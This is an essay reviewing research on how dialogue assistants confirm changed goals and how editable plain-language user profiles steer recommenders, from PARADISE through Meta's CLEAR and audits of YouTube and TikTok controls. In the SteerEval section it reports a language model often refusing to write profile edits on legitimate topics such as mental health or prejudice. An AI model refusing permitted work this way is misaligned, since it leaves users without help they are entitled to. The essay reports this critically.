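Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two Italian train-timetable systems. The one that confirmed explicitly completed more requests, but conversations with the one that confirmed implicitly were about half as long. They had no way to decide whether completing more requests mattered more than keeping conversations short.

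Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, proposed to let users' satisfaction ratings settle the question. Their formula is

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures how often the system and user exchanged the right information, corrected for agreement by chance. Each cᵢ measures something the system should keep low, such as the number of turns or of attempts to repair a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that all the measures share a scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression, which estimates how strongly each measure predicts users' satisfaction.

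Suppose explicit confirmation raises task success by 0.3 standard deviations and the number of turns by 0.5 standard deviations. By this formula, explicit confirmation is better overall only if the weight on success is more than 1.67 times the weight on turns.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data, partly modelled on Danieli and Gerbino's results. In these data, task success and the number of repairs predicted satisfaction. The total number of utterances did not improve the prediction, because longer conversations also had more repairs. The system with implicit confirmation scored slightly higher despite its lower success rate. Their real experiments compared other features, such as whether the system or the caller led the conversation, so they did not establish which form of confirmation people prefer.

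Whether a system should restate a goal for approval may depend on the user. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan (1999) had 20 people complete four tasks each with TOOT, a spoken dialogue system. Some versions let users change how the system conducted the conversation, and others did not. The adaptable version generally did better, but the benefit depended on how the system behaved at the start.

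Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, found that task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well in conversations between librarians and library users. Satisfaction ratings can also miss a changed goal, since a shopper who never notices that her price limit has been dropped may still be satisfied.

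### Suggesting without selecting

Assistants built on language models can combine the forms of confirmation. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, describe an assistant for booking cinema tickets that follows three rules:

- Act when the user's intent is clear, for example when she names a film or agrees to a suggestion.
- Suggest an option when her preferences point to a best match that she has not chosen.
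- Ask when several options remain and nothing she has said separates them.

A user's preference can lead MAESTRO to suggest a film but not to select it. One participant said he wanted a cult comedy, preferably the lower-rated one. MAESTRO displayed each film's genre and rating, pointed out *Slime Beach Weekend* and asked whether he wanted it. It selected the film only after he said yes.

MAESTRO also separates hard preferences, which an option must meet, from soft ones. It hides options that break a hard preference, and a "Show All" button brings them back. For soft preferences, it only reorders or highlights options. In the headphone session, "should be under $100" would count as hard, so the $130 model would not appear unless the shopper clicked "Show All". A wish for less traffic noise would count as soft and would only move pairs that block more noise up the list.

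The rules protect selections better than they protect stored preferences. When a user says something that conflicts with an earlier preference, MAESTRO updates its record without asking. If she repeats a soft preference without a word such as "prefer" or "ideally", MAESTRO turns it into a hard one and may start hiding options. The assistant announces each change to the display, but this is an implicit confirmation with an undo option, and she may overlook it.

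Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with 33 students, who booked tickets by text and by voice, with and without its special features.

| | Text, without | Text, with | Voice, without | Voice, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard preferences unmet in the final booking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Choices along the way that broke a hard preference | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Fully correct bookings | 61% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
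| Time in seconds | 349 | 403 | 406 | 467 |
| Messages from the assistant | 29.6 | 49.3 | 36.5 | 55.8 |

With text and voice combined, the reductions in the first two rows were statistically significant, though the first only narrowly (p = 0.047). The differences in correct bookings and time were not significant. Twenty-six of the 33 students ranked a version with the special features first. Some students found the extra messages tiresome in voice mode, where they had to wait for the assistant to finish speaking.

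The experiment does not show whether the rules for acting, suggesting and asking helped, because the simpler assistant followed them too. The versions differed in screen layout, record of preferences, changes to the display and advice about going back a step. Every student also had fixed requirements, so nobody had a real change of mind for the assistant to confirm.

People may also need help working out what they want before a system can restate their goal. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed roughly half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts, such as how much sarcasm to allow. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions on their own.

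Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. Preferences in the other group were split almost evenly. The questions therefore seem to have helped more than an extra round of writing did.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people often discover a preference only when they see a post they react to strongly. This is a good reason to let people revise earlier answers once they see the results. A shopper may likewise learn what $100 buys only when the first list appears. If the assistant keeps her limit visible and editable, she can change it without waiting for a question.

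### Changes that may deserve an explicit check

A system has four main reasons to ask about a changed goal: the change drops a hard limit, contradicts something the user said, has a costly or lasting effect, or began with the system's own suggestion. None of the experiments above added a check for one of these reasons while keeping everything else the same, so the case for each rests mostly on argument and indirect evidence. Several reasons can apply at once. When the $240 travel headphones reach the top of the list, a single restatement of the old and new purpose and price would cover everything the shopper needs to approve.

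The case for asking is clearest when the assistant would drop a hard limit, because it would otherwise overrule something the shopper said. The argument against asking is that people often give a round figure as a starting point, and a shopper who opens a $130 model can see its price. The assistant could also keep the limit and show more expensive pairs in a separate row, which leaves the working goal the same until she chooses to change it. Similarly, if no option meets a hard preference, MAESTRO explains the problem and suggests returning to an earlier choice. Its users ended up with fewer unmet requirements, but the experiment tested how well the assistant kept to limits, not whether it should ask before dropping one.

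A contradiction is harder to judge. If the shopper says the headphones are for flights after all, she has changed her mind, and asking her to approve what she just said would be tedious. A check is more useful when her words conflict with an inference, for example if she said the headphones were for running but the assistant infers from her questions about battery life that they are for travel. The closest evidence comes from telephone systems that change their behaviour when a call seems to be going wrong. Those systems were looking for misheard speech, which is easier to recognise than a mistaken inference about someone's plans.

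The cost-benefit rule supports a check before a costly or lasting step, such as placing an order or saving "spends about $240 on headphones" to a profile. But the checkout page already shows the price of an order, so another question may only add a click. A check is easier to justify for a saved preference, because its effects may appear weeks later, when the user no longer remembers the session, though a visible entry that the user can delete may be enough. Lee and colleagues recommend that assistants act on their own only where the user can easily undo the result, a principle they drew from their study but did not test separately. Asking at the right time isn't enough, because people in Yan's experiment often approved extra actions, including spending money.

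Changes that began with the system's own suggestion are the most likely to be recommender drift, but asking a question after every suggestion would make recommendations tiresome. If the system asks after the cheaper pairs have left the screen, the shopper's "yes" is weaker evidence of what she wants, as is her click on a $240 model. Asking when the first $130 model appears, while the cheaper pairs are still visible, would give her a fairer comparison.

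None of the studies described here tested this last kind of check. The feed interviews come close, since the interviewer suggested directions and examples, but the results do not separate the preferences people brought with them from those the questions prompted. A shop could test the check by randomly varying whether the assistant suggests a more expensive model and whether it asks before raising the limit. It could then compare how many shoppers in each group keep their headphones and, a few weeks later, say they would spend the same again.

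## Profiles in plain language that users can edit: offline tests

A shopper who restores her price limit may have to do so again next week, because the correction applies only to the current session. Some recommenders instead keep a natural-language profile, a readable text or list of interests that guides what they show, which she can edit so that she has to make the correction only once. Researchers have mostly tested these profiles offline, using stored records of what people bought, watched or read.

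### From a history to a readable profile

Most recommenders represent a person's tastes as a vector, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long. In a common design, each item has a vector too, and the system scores an item by multiplying the two vectors' matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit people's past choices. No single number stands for "running" or "under $100", so a shopper who looked at her vector couldn't tell which numbers to correct.

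A natural-language profile replaces the vector with text. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, produced profiles for 64 employees of the music service Deezer. For each person, a program listed 15 frequently played tracks with their genres, release years and play counts, and a language model summarised the list in a paragraph. One list combined Latin pop and electronic music with eight plays of "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". Google's Gemini inferred that the listener also used music to relax. The listener rated this profile 7 out of 7 and gave 4 to each of two other models' profiles based on the same list.

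A recommender can use a plain-language profile to rank items in several ways. A language model can read the profile beside each item's description and predict a score. An embedding model, which converts texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that similar texts get similar vectors, can find the items whose descriptions are closest to the profile. A trained encoder can convert the profile into the vectors used by an existing recommender. The last two methods rank items using vectors, but they compute the profile's vector from its text, so editing the text can change the ranking.

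After the headphone session, the shopper's profile might read: "Runs regularly and buys light, sweat-resistant gear. Wants noise-cancelling headphones for travel, around $240." Suppose she replaces the second sentence with "Wants headphones for running, under $100, and doesn't need noise cancelling." The ranking should then change roughly like this:

| Headphones | Position before the edit | Position after |
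|---|---|---|
| Noise-cancelling travel pair, $240 | 1 | 4 |
| Noise-cancelling travel pair, $190 | 2 | 3 |
| Running pair, $130 | 3 | 2 |
| Running pair, $80 | 4 | 1 |

### An edit as a standing confirmation

Her edit works like an explicit confirmation that carries over to later sessions. Without it, an assistant might have to ask about her budget every time she looked at headphones. People in the product-finding experiment took about 7 seconds to answer a question, so an edit that took a minute would start saving time at the ninth session.

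The same persistence can cause mistakes. The new sentence will be wrong when she wants a present for her father, or when her budget changes and she has forgotten that the profile exists. The system should therefore usually give her current request priority over her profile.

The edit also confirms only the sentence she wrote. She may have left the one about running gear unchanged because it is true or because she didn't read it. Silence after an implicit confirmation is ambiguous in the same way. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) suggest dividing a profile into preferences the user has stated or confirmed and inferences the user hasn't checked.

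### From keywords to paragraphs

Before language models, news and document filters let people edit profiles made of keywords, though Radlinski and colleagues note that users of early systems failed to improve their results this way. In 2019, Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan used templates to write sentences about a user's tastes, such as that the person dislikes one kind of film unless it has some other quality. Users could remove parts of these sentences but not write their own.

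In their 2022 proposal, Radlinski and colleagues went further and wanted the recommender to choose items based solely on a text that the user could freely rewrite. They call a text scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. A longer profile can describe more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check.

In an invented example from Radlinski and colleagues, a system concludes from a film fan's ratings that he dislikes romantic comedies. He corrects this to a dislike of films about drunken behaviour and adds that he enjoys "more refined romantic comedies", and *Roman Holiday* replaces *The Waterboy* among his recommendations. The researchers showed that LaMDA, a Google language model, could suggest suitable films from one-line descriptions, but they left profiles covering all of a person's tastes to later research.

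*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) represents a user's profile as a list of concepts instead of prose. Its system, LACE, picks concepts that describe the research papers a person has chosen and links each concept to the relevant sentences in those papers. If the person excludes a concept, LACE ignores the sentences linked to it.

Two projects in 2024 wrote user profiles as paragraphs. Ramos and colleagues had a language model summarise a person's reviews, then trained a second model to predict ratings from the summary. *TEARS* (2024), by Penaloza and colleagues, combines a written summary with the vector of a conventional recommender. According to *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024), training *TEARS* aligns the two representations so that editing the summary can change the recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an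 editable profile connected to a recommender already in use.

### Simulated edits: whether the ranking follows

A profile is steerable only if editing it measurably changes later recommendations, and an edit can easily have no effect. Most researchers test this by having a program or a language model make the edits. In Mysore and colleagues' simulation, a score for how well the top 20 papers covered a concept rose from 36.7 to 49.8 when the concept was selected, and fell to 25.9 when it was excluded. Swapping a concept for a near-synonym hardly changed the quality of the recommendations, which is the desired result.

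In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) retrained Ramos and colleagues' recommender, reusing the original profiles written by the open-weight model Llama 2. It predicted Amazon film ratings about as well as before, with a typical error of 0.952 stars compared with the published 0.944. A conventional recommender had a lower error of 0.925.

They then edited a profile to change its stated taste from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, and scored 330 films with each version. Predicted ratings rose by 0.07 stars on average, with no statistically significant difference between romance, action and crime films. Crime films moved up fewer than four places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. Neither change was clearly different from chance.

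The training data explain why. Every example was a film that someone had chosen and reviewed, so the model could predict ratings fairly well by learning two things: how generous each reviewer was and how well people generally liked each film. In simplified form,

predicted rating = a(profile) + b(film) + c(profile, film)

Only the last term can put different films at the top for different people. It accounted for 16.1% of the variation in predicted ratings with titles and descriptions, and 4.1% with titles alone. An edit that mainly changes *a* raises or lowers the predicted ratings of all films together and doesn't change their order.

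Mamie and van den Bergh confirmed the problem with a harder test. For each of 200 people, they mixed one film the person had chosen with 99 that person had never reviewed. A conventional recommender trained to rank films placed the chosen film above about 81% of the others, and sorting by popularity placed it above 70%. The profile-based model placed it above only 51% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another conventional recommender, trained on ratings, reached only 55%, which suggests that the problem comes from the training goal rather than the use of text.

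Their paper still concludes that users can steer predictions by modifying a profile. Its results support this for the size of the predicted ratings, but not for which films rank highest. The steering test covered only two edits to a single profile, and their code's default recommender is GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested far more edits. It covered 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each one, the researchers edited ten people's profiles to request more or fewer such films, which gave 940 cases in each direction. The recommender ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after each edit.

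Zhou and colleagues report the change in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen film on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen film off it. With 50 films of each kind, multiplying the change by 50 gives the average number of places the on-topic films moved. If the two kinds were evenly mixed at first, a perfect response would move the on-topic films an average of 25 places.

| Test | Edit asking for more | Edit asking for fewer |
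|---|---|---|
| Language model as ranker, all topics | Up 2.4 places | Down 1.3 places |
| Genres only | Up 5.5 | Down 3.3 |
| Content warnings only | Up 1.6 | Down 0.8 |
| All topics, with the answer added to each film's description | Up 6.5 | Down 8.4 |
| Embedding model as ranker, all topics | Up 3.2 | Up 2.4 |

The language model usually moved films in the right direction, but not far. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies moved those films down by less than a tenth of a place on average. The model often lacked information about which films a warning applied to, and adding this information to the descriptions greatly strengthened the effect. A shop could therefore make edits more effective by improving its product data, for example by recording which headphones resist sweat.

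The embedding model did the opposite when people asked for less of something. Any mention of a topic, even a negative one, seems to bring the profile closer to items about that topic. The shopper's words "doesn't need noise cancelling" might therefore move noise-cancelling pairs up her list. The language model avoids this error but is slow, taking about 40 minutes to run ten cases on one graphics processor.

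Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, probably because an added sentence can leave a contradictory one in place. If the shopper adds "under $100" without deleting "around $240", she may get only part of the effect. They also had to set aside 53 of 128 content warnings because the language model, Llama 3.1, often refused to write the edit or misinterpreted it. Many of these warnings concerned prejudice, graphic images or mental health, subjects that someone might have good reason to mention.

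An edit should also leave the rest of a person's tastes intact. Zhou and colleagues tested this by tracking where the film each person actually watched next ranked among 50 films that matched the topic as closely as it did. In three of four conditions, it moved by less than one place. In the fourth, where the edit asked for more of the topic and the film fitted it, the average position fell from about 21 to 24.5. A random order would give about 25, so the recommender lost most of its already small advantage over chance.

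### Adding a profile to an existing recommender

The CCBR system attaches a profile to a recommender that already ranks well, which avoids the weakness in Ramos and colleagues' training. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built it in these steps:

1. A model that can process images, audio or video describes each item without seeing its title or maker.
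2. A language model combines the descriptions of a person's past items into a profile.
3. An encoder turns the profile into a vector, and training matches it to the vector that the existing recommender holds for the same person.
4. A copy of the recommender's scoring component, adjusted to work with the text, ranks the catalogue.

Öncel and colleagues tested profile edits by having another language model add or remove one attribute at a time, such as a film genre. They then compared the share of the top 20 items with that attribute before and after the edit. Removing a genre clearly reduced its share, while adding one worked better for some genres than for others. Drama's share was hard to change because half of the films in the catalogue are labelled as drama. CCBR responded more strongly to edits than TEARS in the tests that compared them.

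Statements of dislike again needed special treatment. When an edit changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", the standard version, trained only on profiles of what people liked, did not reliably show less horror. A version also trained on profiles of disliked films reliably showed less.

Readable profiles made recommendations less accurate. Öncel and colleagues attached CCBR to seven recommenders and measured the quality of the top 100 results (nDCG@100). Quality was 3% to 6% lower than with the original recommenders for films, 3% to 18% lower for clothing and 9% to 32% lower for music. They describe the results as competitive, which is fair for films but generous for music. A shop would have to weigh somewhat worse recommendations for everyone against better control for users who edit their profiles.

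### Profiles that read well but recommend badly

People may recognise themselves in a profile that is of little use for ranking. In the Deezer study, each person rated 12 profiles of their own taste and five of other people's on a seven-point scale, and generally preferred their own. But when Sguerra and colleagues used the profiles to pick out tracks that the person had played, higher-rated profiles led to only slightly better results with two of the three language models and no better results with the third.

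"Enjoys a diverse mix of music" may be true of someone without helping a system choose between tracks. A profile may also leave out what a person would like to hear more of. One participant was sad to find no mention of Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which he loved but seldom played because he didn't know how to find good tracks. An edit could add them, but a test based on past listening might count that edit as a mistake.

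Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a service could keep separate profiles, one for the user to read and one for making recommendations. That might improve both, but it would defeat the purpose of editing, because the recommender wouldn't use the goal that the shopper confirmed by correcting her profile.

Better ranking methods may be a more useful reply to the objection. *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) tests methods for recommending scientific papers. A language model wrote profiles of 1,000 researchers from the earlier half of their publications. For each researcher, every recommender then ranked 1,000 candidate papers to find those the researcher cited in the later half.

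| Ranking method | Quality of the top ten (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|
| BM25, matching words | 0.287 |
| BM25 with extra search terms from its first results | 0.325 |
| Best neural ranker | 0.354 |
| Best language model, re-ordering BM25's top 100 | 0.354 |
| Combination of the last three | 0.448 |

The combination did much better with the same profiles, so a poor recommendation doesn't always mean a poor profile. The test didn't include a comparison that used the researchers' full histories, so it can't measure how much information the summaries lost.

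Broad profiles led to worse rankings than narrow ones with all the main methods. Arustashvili and Balog think a single text represents several unrelated interests poorly. Some of these profiles may also describe more than one person, because the researchers identified authors by name. One sample combines operator theory with a neutrino experiment, and another combines black holes with the quantum Hall effect. SciNUP did not test edits, but an author could easily spot such a mix-up and delete the half about someone else.

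### Edits by real people

Simulated edits are clear, relevant and correctly aimed at the item descriptions, but people may delete the wrong thing. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reported such a case. Ten graduate students collected articles on school shootings and food contamination, using a news recommender that either hid its keyword profile or let them edit it. When they could edit the profile, the recommendations were less accurate, and 75% of the articles they collected were relevant, compared with 87% when it was hidden.

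The student who made the most changes removed 15 keywords and added one, and only 30% of her top 20 recommendations were relevant. Two students who changed nothing got 94% and 100%. Poor recommendations may have prompted some of the editing, and each topic had only five students with an editable profile. But the student who removed 15 keywords did well with the hidden profile, so her poor result probably wasn't due to a lack of skill. An earlier study that Ahn and colleagues cite found that editing could improve poor profiles but usually harmed good ones.

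Mysore and colleagues had better results with 20 computer science researchers, who looked for papers on subjects they knew. The participants corrected the list of concepts, on average deleting about five and adding about one. They then saw 30 recommendations and adjusted the profile to improve them. Ranking quality rose by 20–47%, depending on the measure.

That gain excludes any benefit from the first round of corrections, which came before the starting measurement. Quality also rose, by 18% to 40%, when the same people used a comparison system that only let them exclude papers from the list representing their interests. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that readable profiles were the best way to collect feedback.

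The two experiments may have produced different results because a concept covers a group of papers, while deleting a single keyword can remove information the recommender relies on. Mysore and colleagues' participants also knew their own interests, whereas the students were researching assigned topics. But even people describing their own tastes may need help. In the Bluesky feed experiment, those who revised a description without an interview were almost evenly split between the old feed and the new one.

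All of these people edited because a study asked them to. Most users of Gemini's research mode start the research without changing the plan, and they may be no more willing to maintain a profile. Radlinski and colleagues accept that people will edit only if it takes little effort and soon produces a visible improvement. They suggest offering ready-made statements for people to choose from, and Mysore and colleagues' participants preferred choosing to writing. While adjusting their recommendations, these participants selected or excluded concepts 7.2 times on average and added only 0.68 new ones.

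Simulated tests measure an edit's effect on the user who makes it. If one user in twenty edits and the rest see no change, the average benefit across all users is a twentieth of that effect. A low rate of editing matters less if the users with the worst profiles are the ones who edit, since each correction can last for months.

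## Edited profiles in deployed recommenders

Meta's recommenders for Instagram and Facebook include an editable user profile, so its engineers could measure what happens when people edit their profiles without a researcher asking them to. *CLEAR* described the system in October 2026. Instagram users can open and change their profile on a page called Your Algorithm, among other places.

### From recent activity to an edited feed

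Suppose someone watches a lot of reality television on Instagram and would rather see videos about painting. CLEAR builds her profile and acts on her edits in these steps:

1. A language model reads a shortened record of her recent activity, chosen to cover many topics, and proposes interests as short phrases such as "reality TV".
2. The system looks through her own history for activity that supports each phrase. It drops phrases with fewer than three supporting events, and treats two phrases as duplicates if the same activity supports both.
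3. She sees a ranked selection of the remaining interests. The recommender also uses some that she doesn't see.
4. She removes reality TV and adds painting. The system stores both changes apart from its own inferences.
5. It searches for painting videos by matching words, by comparing embeddings, by starting from any related posts in her history, and with a generative model. It discards videos that are off topic and adds the rest to the ordinary candidates.
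6. The ranking programs temporarily boost the painting videos, and the system can reserve a few top places for them. Otherwise they would have to compete with videos on subjects she has watched for months.
7. A counter tracks how much painting she has recently seen. A high count weakens the boost so that painting doesn't flood her feed, and when the count falls, the system can search for more.

The rule in step 2 makes profiles more accurate but less complete. Meta's engineers compared profiles with reference lists written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of profile interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the profiles covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a list that people read, but missing interests are harder for users to notice than wrong ones because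 users have to think of them unprompted.

### Edits that override inferences

Inferred interests can expire when the activity behind them fades. Interests that the user has added or removed stay that way until she changes them, whatever the language model infers later. Otherwise, if she had removed reality TV and a friend sent her a few clips from a reality show, the next update might put it back on her list. Keeping her edits separate also records which entries she chose.

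*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, in which a language model combines each new request with the existing profile, merging similar interests, deleting contradictory records and adding related interests. This keeps the profile tidy, but the model has to decide which of two conflicting requests still applies, and it may add interests that the user never mentioned.

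An added interest lasts, so it can become out of date. CLEAR limits the effect on the user's feed, because once the interest is no longer new, the system's advance searches include it only if its recent views pass a threshold.

### Whether edits reach the feed

Meta asked 393 people to rate 7,261 interests from their own profiles, about 18 each, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without being interested, 29% were passing interests, and 21% were not interests of theirs at all. The ratings cover only the interests shown, so they don't measure what the profiles left out.

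Among people who added interests and then viewed more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of each person's new interests led to at least one matching video later the same day. The system itself classified videos as matching, but a separate language model rated 87.2% of a sample of these matches as on topic. If each successful interest had received only one video, the share of new interests with a genuine match would be closer to 69%.

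Some of those videos would have appeared without the special treatment. To measure how much it added, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of the system with more and more of it switched off.

| Part switched off, in order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top places | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
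| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of them together | 33.5 points |

These losses depend on the order in which Meta removed the parts. It switched off the searches last, when no boosts or reserved places remained to help the videos they found. Switching off the searches first might have caused a larger loss and would have left fewer videos for the boosts to lift. The ranking of the three parts also depends on the measure. When the engineers counted only matches among the first 16 videos, each part accounted for 12 to 13 points.

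The total of 33.5 points is more informative because it compares the full system with a version that has none of these parts. If the full system also delivered a match for about 80% of new interests in this test, roughly 46% would have had one without any special treatment. This is an estimate, since the test used a slightly narrower definition of a match. People probably often add subjects they have already begun to watch.

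The evidence on removed interests is thinner. CLEAR's usual filter blocks videos from the same group as the removed interest. In a randomised test, Meta also ranked similar videos lower, and the share of removed interests that reappeared fell by 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% at 28 days. These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. Both groups had the usual filter, so the test doesn't measure how much removing an interest achieves compared with leaving it on the list.

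### Matching videos and satisfied users

A user may get plenty of painting videos and still not enjoy the feed. People who had added at least one interest and saw videos matching it liked 11.55% of those videos, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each.

The boosts may explain the extra skipping, because they raise videos that the ordinary ranking would have put lower. A person who replaces reality television with painting may watch less and be happier with what she watches, so shorter viewing isn't necessarily a failure. These figures compare different videos shown to the same people, so they don't show what would have happened without the edits. In the paper's experiments, Meta never compared people who had the editor with people who didn't and asked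 them which feed they preferred. Meta also designed the system, ran the tests and chose which results to publish.

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring satisfaction, though they were also testing their own company's product. Over several months, they gave a random group of adults in the United States and Canada new feedback buttons that a language model wrote for each post. Someone could object to a post's subject or style, for example, instead of calling it "spam". The system then removed or moved later posts accordingly.

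| Change from the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Buttons and changed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |

Better buttons alone collected more feedback but didn't clearly improve the feed. The changed ranking brought only a small improvement on average, perhaps because most people gave no feedback for the system to act on. The test also left out typed and spoken requests, which the full product accepts.

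### Independent tests of feedback buttons

Researchers outside the platforms can't see the stored profiles, so they have mostly tested simpler controls such as "Not interested". The largest of these tests, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), studied YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing in the control group, depending on random assignment.

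The researchers then compared each video a person had rejected with those YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants labelled about 40,000 of these pairs, counting a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* summarises the results, shown in the first column of figures below.

The second column comes from *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), a study of 139 simulated accounts run in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one subject, such as antitheism or the political right, and then used a single method 40 times to try to remove that subject from its recommendations.

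| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage, simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control for the volunteers and the most effective for the simulated accounts. A likely reason is that the simulated accounts used it more persistently. They pressed the button whenever their subject appeared and watched nothing in between, while a volunteer might press it once and then watch something similar. The simulated accounts also had an easier test, because Liu and colleagues' figures cover only the homepage, while Mozilla's also include the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods had a significant effect on those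 recommendations.

YouTube disputed what Mozilla had counted as a failure. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is partly fair, since a person who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news of it, and Mozilla's assistants judged which videos were similar without asking her. The objection is weaker for blocked channels, where the user's instruction is clear. *Meager and inadequate*, the part of Mozilla's report on the experiment, found that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1% after people had asked YouTube not to recommend it. Some of them may have watched the channel again, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

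In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when someone returns to a subject they have rejected. They ran simulated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and copied accounts to try different actions from the same viewing history. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not clearly different from that for accounts with no interest in cooking.

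The effect did not always last. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected the subject for 200 videos and then began watching it again. The subject returned in 5 of the 15 runs after the accounts had used the button, and in 11 after they had only skipped videos. Kaplan and colleagues counted a return when the account saw significantly more of the subject than a matching account that kept rejecting it. Real users also like, share and follow, so their rates could be quite different.

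A user who again watches videos on a topic she removed may have changed her mind or lapsed. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch one betting video late at night, and a recommender that treats this as a new preference will undo her deliberate decision. CLEAR's rule suits her better because the removal would stand until she lifted it, though Meta's own test found that removed interests can still reappear. The rule would also be slower to help someone who had simply started to enjoy cooking again.

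### Other feeds that people can edit

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the feature reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, and one edit now applies to all three. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change the interest. They can therefore correct a mistake where they notice it, without needing to remember that the profile exists.

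On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a request to change the feed lasts three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that people write a public post beginning "Dear Algo", followed by what they want more or less of. This suits someone who wants basketball posts during a game or who is avoiding spoilers for a television series. The person giving up gambling would have to repeat her request every three days where anyone could read it, so the feature suits her much less well.

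TikTok lets people set how often they see each of more than ten broad topics, but its *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) warns that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". To eliminate a topic, users can list words to filter out. A newer version of the filter also blocks similar words and shows users which ones it has added, so they can at least see how the system has interpreted their request.

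Music services have an extra reason to offer corrections, because people often play music that doesn't reflect their taste. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) mentions music for sleeping, music for children and shared accounts. Spotify first addressed the problem with a button that excludes a playlist from the listener's taste profile. In March 2026, Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced that listeners would be able to review the profile itself and use it to steer their home page, starting with a trial for paying subscribers in New Zealand.

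### How many people open and edit a profile

*CLEAR* doesn't report what share of users open their profile, edit it, or return to edit it again. Its figures on added interests cover only users who had added one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people volunteer feedback and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking, but they give no percentage either.

TikTok reports that its filters have removed over 200 million words from feeds. If this is the number of words people entered, the filters could have had anywhere from 2 million users, with 100 words each (apparently the limit at the time), to 200 million, with one word each. That is 0.2% to 20% of TikTok's roughly one billion users.

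Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults about YouTube's simpler controls, and 274 passed the attention checks. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated that 56% of users knew about "Not interested" and 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to deal with them, so probably a little under half of all users with unwanted recommendations had ever pressed it. Pressing a button takes less effort than reviewing a profile, so the share of users who have edited a profile is probably lower.

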